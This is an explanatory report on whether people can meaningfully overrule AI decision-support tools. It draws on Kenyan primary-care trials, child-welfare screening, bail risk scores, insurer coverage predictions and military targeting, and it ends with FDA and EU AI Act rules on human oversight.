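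Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. From March, when the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also made 32 per cent fewer errors in recording the patient's history and examination.

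These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could be due to chance.

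OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, and recruited the physicians who rated the notes, and several authors worked there. Blinding the raters offers some protection against bias, but they could judge only what clinicians had written. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than chance.

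With the extra checking, a typical visit lasted 16 minutes, compared with 13 without the tool. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients did not respond to the call.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. Korom and colleagues found none in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. Seven of the reports came from clinicians with the tool, and in three of those, following its alerts would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. In one of those three, an infant died after the tool had recommended oxygen. The clinician may never have seen the recommendation, because this happened in the first weeks, when red alerts did not always appear.

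### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

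The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients after 3 and 14 days. Family physicians who did not know which clinicians had used the tool judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent), a raw odds ratio of about 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure with the tool, so the adjusted result suggests a benefit while the raw result suggests slight harm.

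### Why the two figures disagree

Agweyu and colleagues assigned clinicians rather than patients to the two groups, and at some clinics the groups saw very different numbers of patients. At the Pipeline clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 90 patients and the others saw 585. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 1,088 and 401. If treatment fails more often at clinics where the tool's users saw more patients than the other clinicians did, the raw total will make the tool look worse than it is.

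An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 failures in 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 20 failures in 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 60 failures in 3,000 (2.0%) | 68 failures in 3,000 (2.3%) |

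Patients in the tool group did better at each clinic but worse overall, because two thirds of them attended the clinic where failure was more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion and gives odds ratios of about 0.74 and 0.80. The trial's adjusted analysis similarly accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians.

Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is likely but not proven. Differences between clinicians may also have contributed, since a few who saw many patients and had unusually high failure rates could shift the raw total without much effect on the adjusted result.

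The adjusted figure is the better guide because it allows for these imbalances, but it does not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these results are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them. Michigan Public reports a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, but that figure refers to the adjusted odds. The raw number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

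### What clinicians did with red alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 responses connected with red alerts. They rated 49.4 per cent as definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4 per cent as mostly so. They considered 4.2 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and were neutral about the rest. Clinicians followed 19.5 per cent of the advice fully and 57.3 per cent partly, and did not follow 23.2 per cent.

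The panel then judged whether each clinician's decision about the advice was clinically justified, and concluded that 71.6 per cent of the 1,000 decisions were not. This figure includes decisions to follow the advice, so it is not the share of rejected alerts that clinicians were wrong to reject. The counts in the article's flow diagram match the reported totals as follows.

| Clinician's response | Justified | Not justified | Total |
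|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| All | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

So in about two thirds of the unjustified decisions, the clinician had accepted some of the advice. The panel approved of 92 per cent of decisions to follow the advice fully, 15 per cent of decisions to follow part of it and 8 per cent of decisions to reject it, so it nearly always thought clinicians should have done everything the tool recommended.

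That is evidence of under-reliance, but perhaps weaker evidence than it appears. The panel rated the tool's advice as well as the clinician's response, so its members may have started from the tool's answer, much as clinicians do. They also worked largely from written records, which may not show, for example, that a clinician skipped a recommended test because the patient could not pay for it. And "appropriate" advice is not always important. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they are seldom wrong.

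The panel considered 42 responses unsafe or inappropriate, which is a reason not to aim for full compliance. Clinicians using the first version had let more than half of the harmful recommendations into their final notes. Penda would learn more by asking clinicians for a short reason when they leave a red alert unresolved. The quality team could then tell which alerts clinicians had rejected for good reason and which they had not read.

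### Better notes without a proven benefit

The trial's clearest result was better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70 per cent higher with the tool for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. This did not lead to a measurable benefit for patients, for several possible reasons.

The trial was too small to detect a modest fall in treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Detecting a fall to 1.5 per cent would take more than four times as many patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

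Treatment failure may also be a poor measure of the tool's effect. Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care illnesses get better without much treatment. In those cases, a correct diagnosis makes little difference to how the patient feels two weeks later. But the benefit of finding a heart defect might take months to appear.

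The trial's measure of treatment failure could even make good care look worse. In the quality study, 8 per cent of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12 per cent of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicines they thought they needed. If an alert stops a clinician from prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic, a dissatisfied patient may be more likely to come back with the same cough, which the trial could count as a treatment failure.

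A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Its alerts respond to what clinicians write, and the physicians who rated quality read the same notes. Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 21.5 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 12.7 per cent fewer in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model.

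The trial's counts of specific actions fit this explanation fairly well. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76 per cent of patients with a high fever when they had the tool and 79 per cent when they did not. With and without the tool, respectively, they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 and 5.5 per cent of the adults assessed, and malnutrition in 38 and 36 per cent of the young children assessed. All of these differences could be chance, and the fever comparison included only 315 patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the language model cost about 4 cents. The fall suggests that treatment did change, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

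The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Clinicians in both groups worked at the same clinics, and one respondent in the earlier study's survey thought that better notes were having a "ripple effect" on colleagues who didn't have the tool. The trial also began only four days after the quality study ended, so some clinicians in the trial's comparison group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult and may have kept the habits they learned.

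Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's high standards left little room for improvement. That is hard to reconcile with the quality study, in which physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool.

The trial's size could by itself explain the lack of a significant result, but it is not evidence of a benefit. The unchanged diagnoses and prescriptions suggest that any benefit is small. A better test would examine patients instead of notes. For example, a second clinician who has not seen the alerts could examine a random sample of patients before they leave and record what treatment they need. Researchers could then compare this with the treatment each patient received. Such a study would need far fewer patients because treatment errors are far more common than treatment failures. Longer notes alone also could not improve the result.

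## Do employers, courts and liability rules leave people free to overrule?

Penda's clinicians could dismiss a red alert with a click. But Penda also counted the alerts each clinician left unresolved and told them how they compared with colleagues, which gave them a small reason not to disagree even when they were right. In other workplaces the reasons are much stronger. Someone who overrules a system may need a supervisor's permission, miss a performance target or face a lawsuit. A well-designed screen can help people notice a wrong suggestion, but it does not protect them from the consequences of rejecting it.

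### Child welfare screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores most calls from 1 to 20. It estimates how likely each child is to be taken into care and how likely someone is to report the child again, then shows the highest score for any child in the call. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the screen labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Screeners can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval. They don't need that approval to investigate a call with a low score.

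A fault in the software then gave some calls the wrong score, often because it recorded zeros where the county's records showed something else. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners saw and did in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Screeners chose to investigate 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that had the label because of the fault. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest.

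The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners had noticed real problems. In the same range, the agency offered the family services after more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated calls.

Screeners were much less successful at correcting scores that were too high. When these scores fell below the top range, screeners investigated the calls about as often as calls with accurate scores. They also investigated more than half of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some screeners from closing these calls. They may also have feared missing an abused child more than sending an investigator needlessly. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

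De-Arteaga and colleagues also counted a score as wrong if it differed from the recalculated one, even though such a score may not have misjudged the danger to a child. The recalculation sometimes used later information, such as a change in who the records named as the perpetrator. Some of the screeners' apparent foresight could therefore reflect what investigators discovered afterwards, though De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have mattered less than the fault.

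Several features of the job probably helped. Screeners had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and could look up the correct entries in the county's records. They had time to check, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also gave no reasons for its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded screeners that they did not need to open the records. The researchers also ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The county could test this by having new screeners assess some old calls without a score.

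### Judges who may ignore the score

Judges can usually reject a risk score without anyone's permission, so the courts show how much that freedom achieves by itself. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial covering 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the trial as the first randomised field trial of its kind. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's risk scores and its recommendation. The percentages below are calculated from the trial's counts.

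| | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Signature bond when the assessment recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the assessment recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The judge saw the assessment but still chose a signature bond in nearly half the cases where it recommended cash bail, so the judge clearly felt free to disagree. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied whether the assessment improved these decisions, but they could not know how defendants who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

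Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and the judge gives 75 of them a signature bond. Of those 75, 60 stay out of trouble in the group without the assessment and 63 in the group with it. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If three more of them received one in the group with the assessment, three fewer must have received cash bail needlessly. Researchers can therefore measure the *change* in needless bail without knowing how much there was in either group.

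In the actual trial, showing the judge the assessment did not significantly change the share of mistaken decisions, and the judge was not reliably right to depart from it. But following it automatically would probably have been worse. The assessment recommended cash bail for about 36 per cent of defendants, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following it would have imposed bail needlessly more often than the judge did. When they gave the same facts to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

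These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, all from one county. They suggest that the judge's discretion protected some defendants from an overly harsh tool, but they do not show that the judge benefited from seeing its output.

In a second trial, the assessment made judges more lenient. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from written files, without a hearing. These judges were generally harsher than the assessment. Showing it to them raised the share of defendants released without cash bail from about 18 to 24 per cent.

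Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful needless bail is compared with a new crime or a missed hearing. Imai and colleagues repeated their analysis with many different weights for these harms. When they gave the harm of cash bail a high weight, decisions made with the assessment tended to be better, while some other weights gave unclear results.

They also point out that a risk score does not show whether bail would change anything, just as a prediction that a student will drop out does not show whether extra teaching would help. So a judge might reasonably treat two defendants with the same score differently, but a court that rated judges by how often they followed the score would count that as an error.

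### An insurer's predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. The families of two patients who have died brought the case in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care.

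HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor advised. The newsletter campaigns against insurers' practices, but the health news site STAT had also reported on pressure to follow the tool, which Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* summarised as pressure on employees to use it to cut costs.

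Such a target would leave an employee little room to depart from the prediction. Suppose an employee handles 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. If the target applies to each patient, the employee can allow an extra 0.2 days, or about five hours. If it applies to the total, the employee has ten extra days across all 50 patients. If one patient needed 14 extra days, the employee would have to send somebody else home earlier than predicted to meet the target. The employee could have all the facts about a patient and still be unable to act on them.

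UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. When the families sued, the company said that the tool was a guide to what help a patient might need, and that it based coverage on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. Both accounts could be partly true. A physician might sign every denial while the target determines which cases reach the physician and what the file recommends. Evidence of how often staff extended a stay beyond the prediction, and what happened to those staff, would settle this.

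The families' claim that the tool has a "90% error rate" is weaker than it sounds. The figure is the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, the high reversal rate suggests that the people who made the original decisions were missing obvious mistakes.

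No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed, including breach of contract. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the remaining claims are based on plan documents promising that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built the tool and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset the deadlines for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of other patients. By September 2026, the court had not made that decision.

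### Twenty seconds for a target

An extreme account of a hurried human check comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A manual check of a sample reportedly found that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. If both figures are right, about 3,700 of those people were not militants.

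One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, and described having "zero added value as a human". The check was often just to confirm that the target was a man. That could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not whether a man was a fighter, a fighter's relative or a civilian using a fighter's old phone.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers could be right even if that rule existed, because they complained about how people carried out the check. The dispute is unresolved because the officers spoke anonymously and outsiders cannot inspect the army's records. Records of how long analysts spent on each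 target, which other intelligence they opened and how many targets they rejected would be better evidence than either account.

An officer in this position also has little reason to slow down. Rejecting a correct identification could let an enemy fighter escape, and commanders might notice. If the officer approves a mistaken one, the person harmed cannot object beforehand.

### What jurors make of a rejected suggestion

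The pressure to defer comes from the courts as well as from employers. As the physicians who helped design DecAide feared, a jury may see from a hospital's records that the software was right and the physician overruled it.

In an experiment published in Nature Health in 2026, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed something that an AI system had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, about 75 per cent of jurors found the radiologist at fault. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag, 53 per cent did. The patient suffered the same harm either way, so jurors were responding to the procedure. Perhaps they took the first reading as a sign that the radiologist had been careful or had formed an independent opinion.

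This gives radiologists a legal reason to read scans first, but doing so may not benefit the patient. In the heart-sound trial, people who decided first were no more accurate overall. Reading every scan twice also takes time that a department could spend on other patients. Even with two readings, most of the mock jurors still blamed the radiologist. They were reading about a hypothetical case, so the experiment does not show how often real patients would sue or win.

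Jurors may also protect physicians who follow an AI system more than those who reject it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how about 2,000 American adults judged a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. But if the AI had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not provide physicians with similar protection.

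Such pressure can change a decision even when the physician reads the evidence correctly. Suppose an AI system flags a shadow on a scan. Missing a tumour would do 100 units of harm to the patient, and a needless biopsy would do 25. If p is the chance that the shadow is a tumour, a biopsy is better for the patient when

100p > 25(1 − p)

which means when p is above 20 per cent. Now suppose that a radiologist who rejects the flag and turns out to be wrong also expects a personal loss of 150 from a lawsuit. If the radiologist counts this loss too, the left side becomes 250p, and the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. Patients with a risk between 9 and 20 per cent would then get biopsies that do them more harm than good on average. Better evidence on the screen would not solve this, because the radiologist already knows the risk.

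A hospital could reduce the imbalance by insuring staff against claims for reasonable overrides and by recording their reasons when they overrule the system. Courts could also hear how often the system raises false alarms. A jury that knows only that the AI was right about one patient may not realise that the radiologist correctly dismisses twenty similar flags a week.

### The moral crumple zone

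In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator with limited control over a machine may get too much of the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but accounts that focused on those mistakes gave less attention to how automation had reduced the pilots' practice at flying by hand and how little the cockpit helped them understand what was happening.

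Experiments on public blame support part of this argument. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examines how people assign blame for crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both had, people blamed the machine less than when it alone was at fault. A person's mistake may therefore draw attention away from a faulty system, although people do not automatically excuse the machine.

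The best reply to Elish is that operators sometimes have real control, and blaming them can then be fair and useful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who expected to answer to others showed less automation bias. A radiologist who has plenty of time, sees clear evidence of a tumour and ignores it should not be able to blame the software. Blame also does not always fall on the nearest person. In the nH Predict case, the families sued the insurer.

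This reply limits Elish's argument more than it refutes it. It justifies blaming people only for mistakes they could have noticed and were free to correct. An employee who follows a wrong prediction because a longer stay would miss the company's target has some responsibility, but the managers who set the target have more. Dividing responsibility this way requires evidence about the employee's working conditions, and the organisation usually holds that evidence.

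### When human oversight excuses a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people often cannot do what the policies expect, such as noticing when a prediction is wrong, and that the policies can make a flawed system seem acceptable by suggesting that someone will catch its errors.

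Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a fraud score that is often wrong. Critics object, so the agency promises that a caseworker will review every case. The caseworker receives 200 cases a day and accepts the score in nearly all of them. The agency can now answer its critics, and it can blame the caseworker if a family unfairly loses its benefits. Without the promise of review, the agency might have had to fix the score or abandon it.

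Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, then provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public, he says, should be able to examine both before the agency goes ahead. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the caseworker and rely on the score alone.

Allegheny County is the best counterexample to general pessimism about oversight. The county investigated 57 per cent of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory. If it had investigated every call with that label, it would have investigated all of the wrongly labelled ones, and it would have had no one to notice the calls whose scores were too low. Software will sometimes fail in ways no one predicted, and an agency that waits for perfect evidence about oversight may have no protection in the meantime.

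But the county's experience supports oversight by people who have their own information, enough time and some freedom to disagree. It offers little support for relying on the caseworker with 200 cases. Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right for a new system, as long as the agency keeps someone with the power to stop the system while collecting that evidence.

### What an organisation can measure

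An organisation can check whether its staff have real authority to overrule AI suggestions. The overall override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but staff who behave very differently can have the same rate. In this invented example, two clinics each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions overridden | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
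| Right suggestions overridden | 40 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Overall override rate | 10% | 10% |

Staff at clinic A reject 60 per cent of wrong suggestions and about 4 per cent of right ones. Staff at clinic B reject 10 per cent of each, which is no better than choosing at random. In Allegheny County, screeners rejected 43 per cent of the wrong mandatory labels and less than 34 per cent of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart somewhat, but far less well than staff at clinic A.

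To split the rate in this way, the organisation must know which suggestions were right. It could ask an experienced colleague to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the suggestion or the original decision. The sample should include suggestions that staff accepted as well as those they rejected. A manager who reviews only the overrides will find only the mistakes people made by disagreeing, and may wrongly conclude that disagreement is the problem. The organisation could also add known errors to old cases, so that it has correct answers to compare against.

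Where nobody can determine the right answer, as with bail, the organisation can measure the software's influence by randomly hiding some suggestions. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70 per cent of the time without seeing it and 76 per cent with it, so most of the agreement did not come from the software's influence. If the figures had been 70 and 99 per cent, the county would have had reason to question whether the judge was still deciding. Comparing outcomes between cases with and without the recommendation would show whether its influence was beneficial. The organisation should also compare override rates between groups of people. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

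Time per decision shows whether staff could have checked the evidence. A short time can be reasonable for an easy case, so the organisation should first measure how long a careful check takes. Suppose it takes five minutes, and three reviewers who each have six hours a day share 540 daily cases. They have two minutes per case and can properly check at most 216. Training or encouragement won't let them check the other 324. Sometimes the records of decision times are enough to raise concern. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches at about one per second.

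Long decision times are less informative, because someone may leave a case open while doing other work. A log of which records the person opened before deciding would help. So would comparing how long it takes to accept a suggestion with how long it takes to reject one. If accepting takes one click but rejecting takes a written explanation and a call to a supervisor, tired staff will probably accept more suggestions.

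Penalties are harder to count, partly because a manager may never write down why someone lost a bonus. The organisation can still compare how it treats people who wrongly override the system with how it treats those who wrongly follow it. If 5 of 50 people in the first group faced a disciplinary review, compared with 1 of 100 in the second, a wrong override was ten times as likely to lead to a review. Some of that difference may be fair if the overrides caused more harm, so the comparison should use mistakes of similar severity.

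The organisation should also look for targets that indirectly penalise disagreement, such as a limit on how far a patient's stay may exceed the prediction. Anonymous interviews can reveal informal pressure, such as when someone stops overriding after a manager questions one of their decisions. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because staff could meet it by rejecting good suggestions. It would be better to remove the penalties for reasonable overrides and then measure whether staff reject more of the wrong suggestions.

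## What do regulators and AI developers require?

An organisation that penalises staff for overriding an AI system is unlikely to choose to measure the effect of doing so, and staff may therefore depend on outside rules to protect their authority. One factor under American medical device law is whether a clinician can review the basis for a suggestion. Under the EU's AI Act, a factor is whether the person in charge can understand, disregard and stop the system. Under European data protection law and a Californian law on health insurers, a factor is whether a person really made the decision.

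### Can the professional review the basis?

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients is generally a medical device, and its maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some *clinical decision support*, software that gives health professionals information or suggestions about a particular patient. A maker can sell an exempt program without first showing the FDA any evidence that it works.

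Software must meet all four criteria to qualify for the exemption. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The table applies the criteria to one of the guidance's examples, a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

| To be exempt, the software must | The antibiotic program |
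|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | Meets this, but would fail if it also analysed spectroscopy data to identify the bacteria |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Meets this, because clinicians routinely use these facts |
| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Fails, because it names one drug instead of giving options |
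| Let the professional review the basis independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation | Depends on what the maker discloses and how urgent the decision is |

The program fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one antibiotic is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Under the previous guidance, from 2022, developers seemed to need to provide a list of options even when only one made sense, as the law firm Covington points out. A program could have met that requirement by adding two drugs that no physician should choose.

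The FDA still considers software with a single recommendation a device, but is choosing not to regulate it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that this lets the agency change its mind later without reinterpreting the law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes such software as potentially exempt, which is not quite the FDA's position.

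Covington adds that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". Suppose guidelines allow either of two antibiotics for pneumonia, but a patient is allergic to one of them. A program that names a single drug would qualify for that patient but apparently not for a patient who could take either. In another FDA example, a diagnostic program shows several possibilities unless the alternatives are "highly improbable". A developer still has to decide whether that means a 5 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance, and the threshold should depend on how dangerous the alternative is.

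The criteria also correspond only loosely to how serious a mistake would be. A program that analyses a photograph of a harmless-looking mole counts as a device because it analyses an image, while one that recommends chemotherapy from a written diagnosis may be exempt. The government can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but only by issuing a formal order after a comment period.

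### What the maker has to disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. The maker should also identify the information the software needs and how staff should obtain it, and explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data the developers used and how well it performed in testing. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and anything missing, corrupted or unexpected. The antibiotic program might show that it found no record of allergies, so that the physician knows to ask.

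Two of the FDA's examples show how disclosure affects whether a program counts as a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program can be exempt because it gives the physician the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings on each drug's label. The depression program's ranking might be just as good, but the program is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

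Another program in the guidance suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, it is a device because the physician cannot see which facts it took from the patient's record, which of them mattered most, or whether the developers tested it on separate data from a suitable mix of patients.

The requirements are sensible, but much of the required information describes the product in general. The most useful items make a particular recommendation easy to check, such as the guideline's conditions shown next to the patient's matching results. The FDA also recommends putting the most relevant information first and making the rest available on request, which should help a busy physician find the useful items.

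The fourth criterion concerns whether clinicians could review the basis for a recommendation, and the experiments give little reason to assume that they will. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said at a public briefing in March, transcribed in the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software using a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. But GPT-4o's written explanations made people follow its predictions more often without improving people's accuracy, and a software maker could offer a similar explanation as the basis for a recommendation.

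Testing the software with clinicians would expose this problem. The FDA may ask for such tests when it doubts that a product qualifies, but Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations about which tests would be enough. A reasonable test would count how many right and wrong recommendations clinicians accept with and without the disclosed information.

### When there is no time to review

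The FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from device regulation, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third criterion for exemption, and the new version places it mainly under the fourth, with little practical effect. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device. A program that recommends treatment for acute back pain after an injury is also a device, although the FDA would not enforce the rules against a similar program for chronic back pain.

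The point at which a decision becomes urgent is less clear. The FDA's policy on single outputs covers a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but not one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. At the briefing, Deoras explained that the shorter forecast leaves too little time for review, but added that this doesn't exclude every recommendation about harm within 24 hours. Alerts and intensive care software aren't automatically devices either. Each case depends on how much time the clinician has before deciding.

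The transfusion card would almost certainly be a device, however well it presented its evidence, because the team has only seconds to act. It would fail the first criterion too, since it uses repeated readings of the child's pulse, which the FDA would probably treat as a pattern from a monitor.

The card could still help. In the trauma experiment, staff given information and a recommendation did better than staff with no support, even though they had little time. Device status lets the FDA require evidence before such a product reaches patients, without banning it. That seems right for a suggestion that nobody can check at the bedside.

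Cooley criticises the FDA for citing only a 2004 aeronautics conference paper to support its concern about automation bias. Newer experiments support the general concern but also cast doubt on using time pressure as the dividing line, since people in the heart-sound trial gave up correct answers even though they could take their time.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. A program that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, regardless of what it discloses. For example, the guidance treats software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose as a device, which is consistent with the FDA's decision to review UpDoc. The agency may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products, but Covington notes that the new guidance includes no new policy on symptom checkers or health chatbots for the public.

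### Can the person understand, disregard and stop the system?

The strictest general duties in the EU's AI Act cover *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and the courts, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider (usually the developer) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it.

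*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand what it can and cannot do and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

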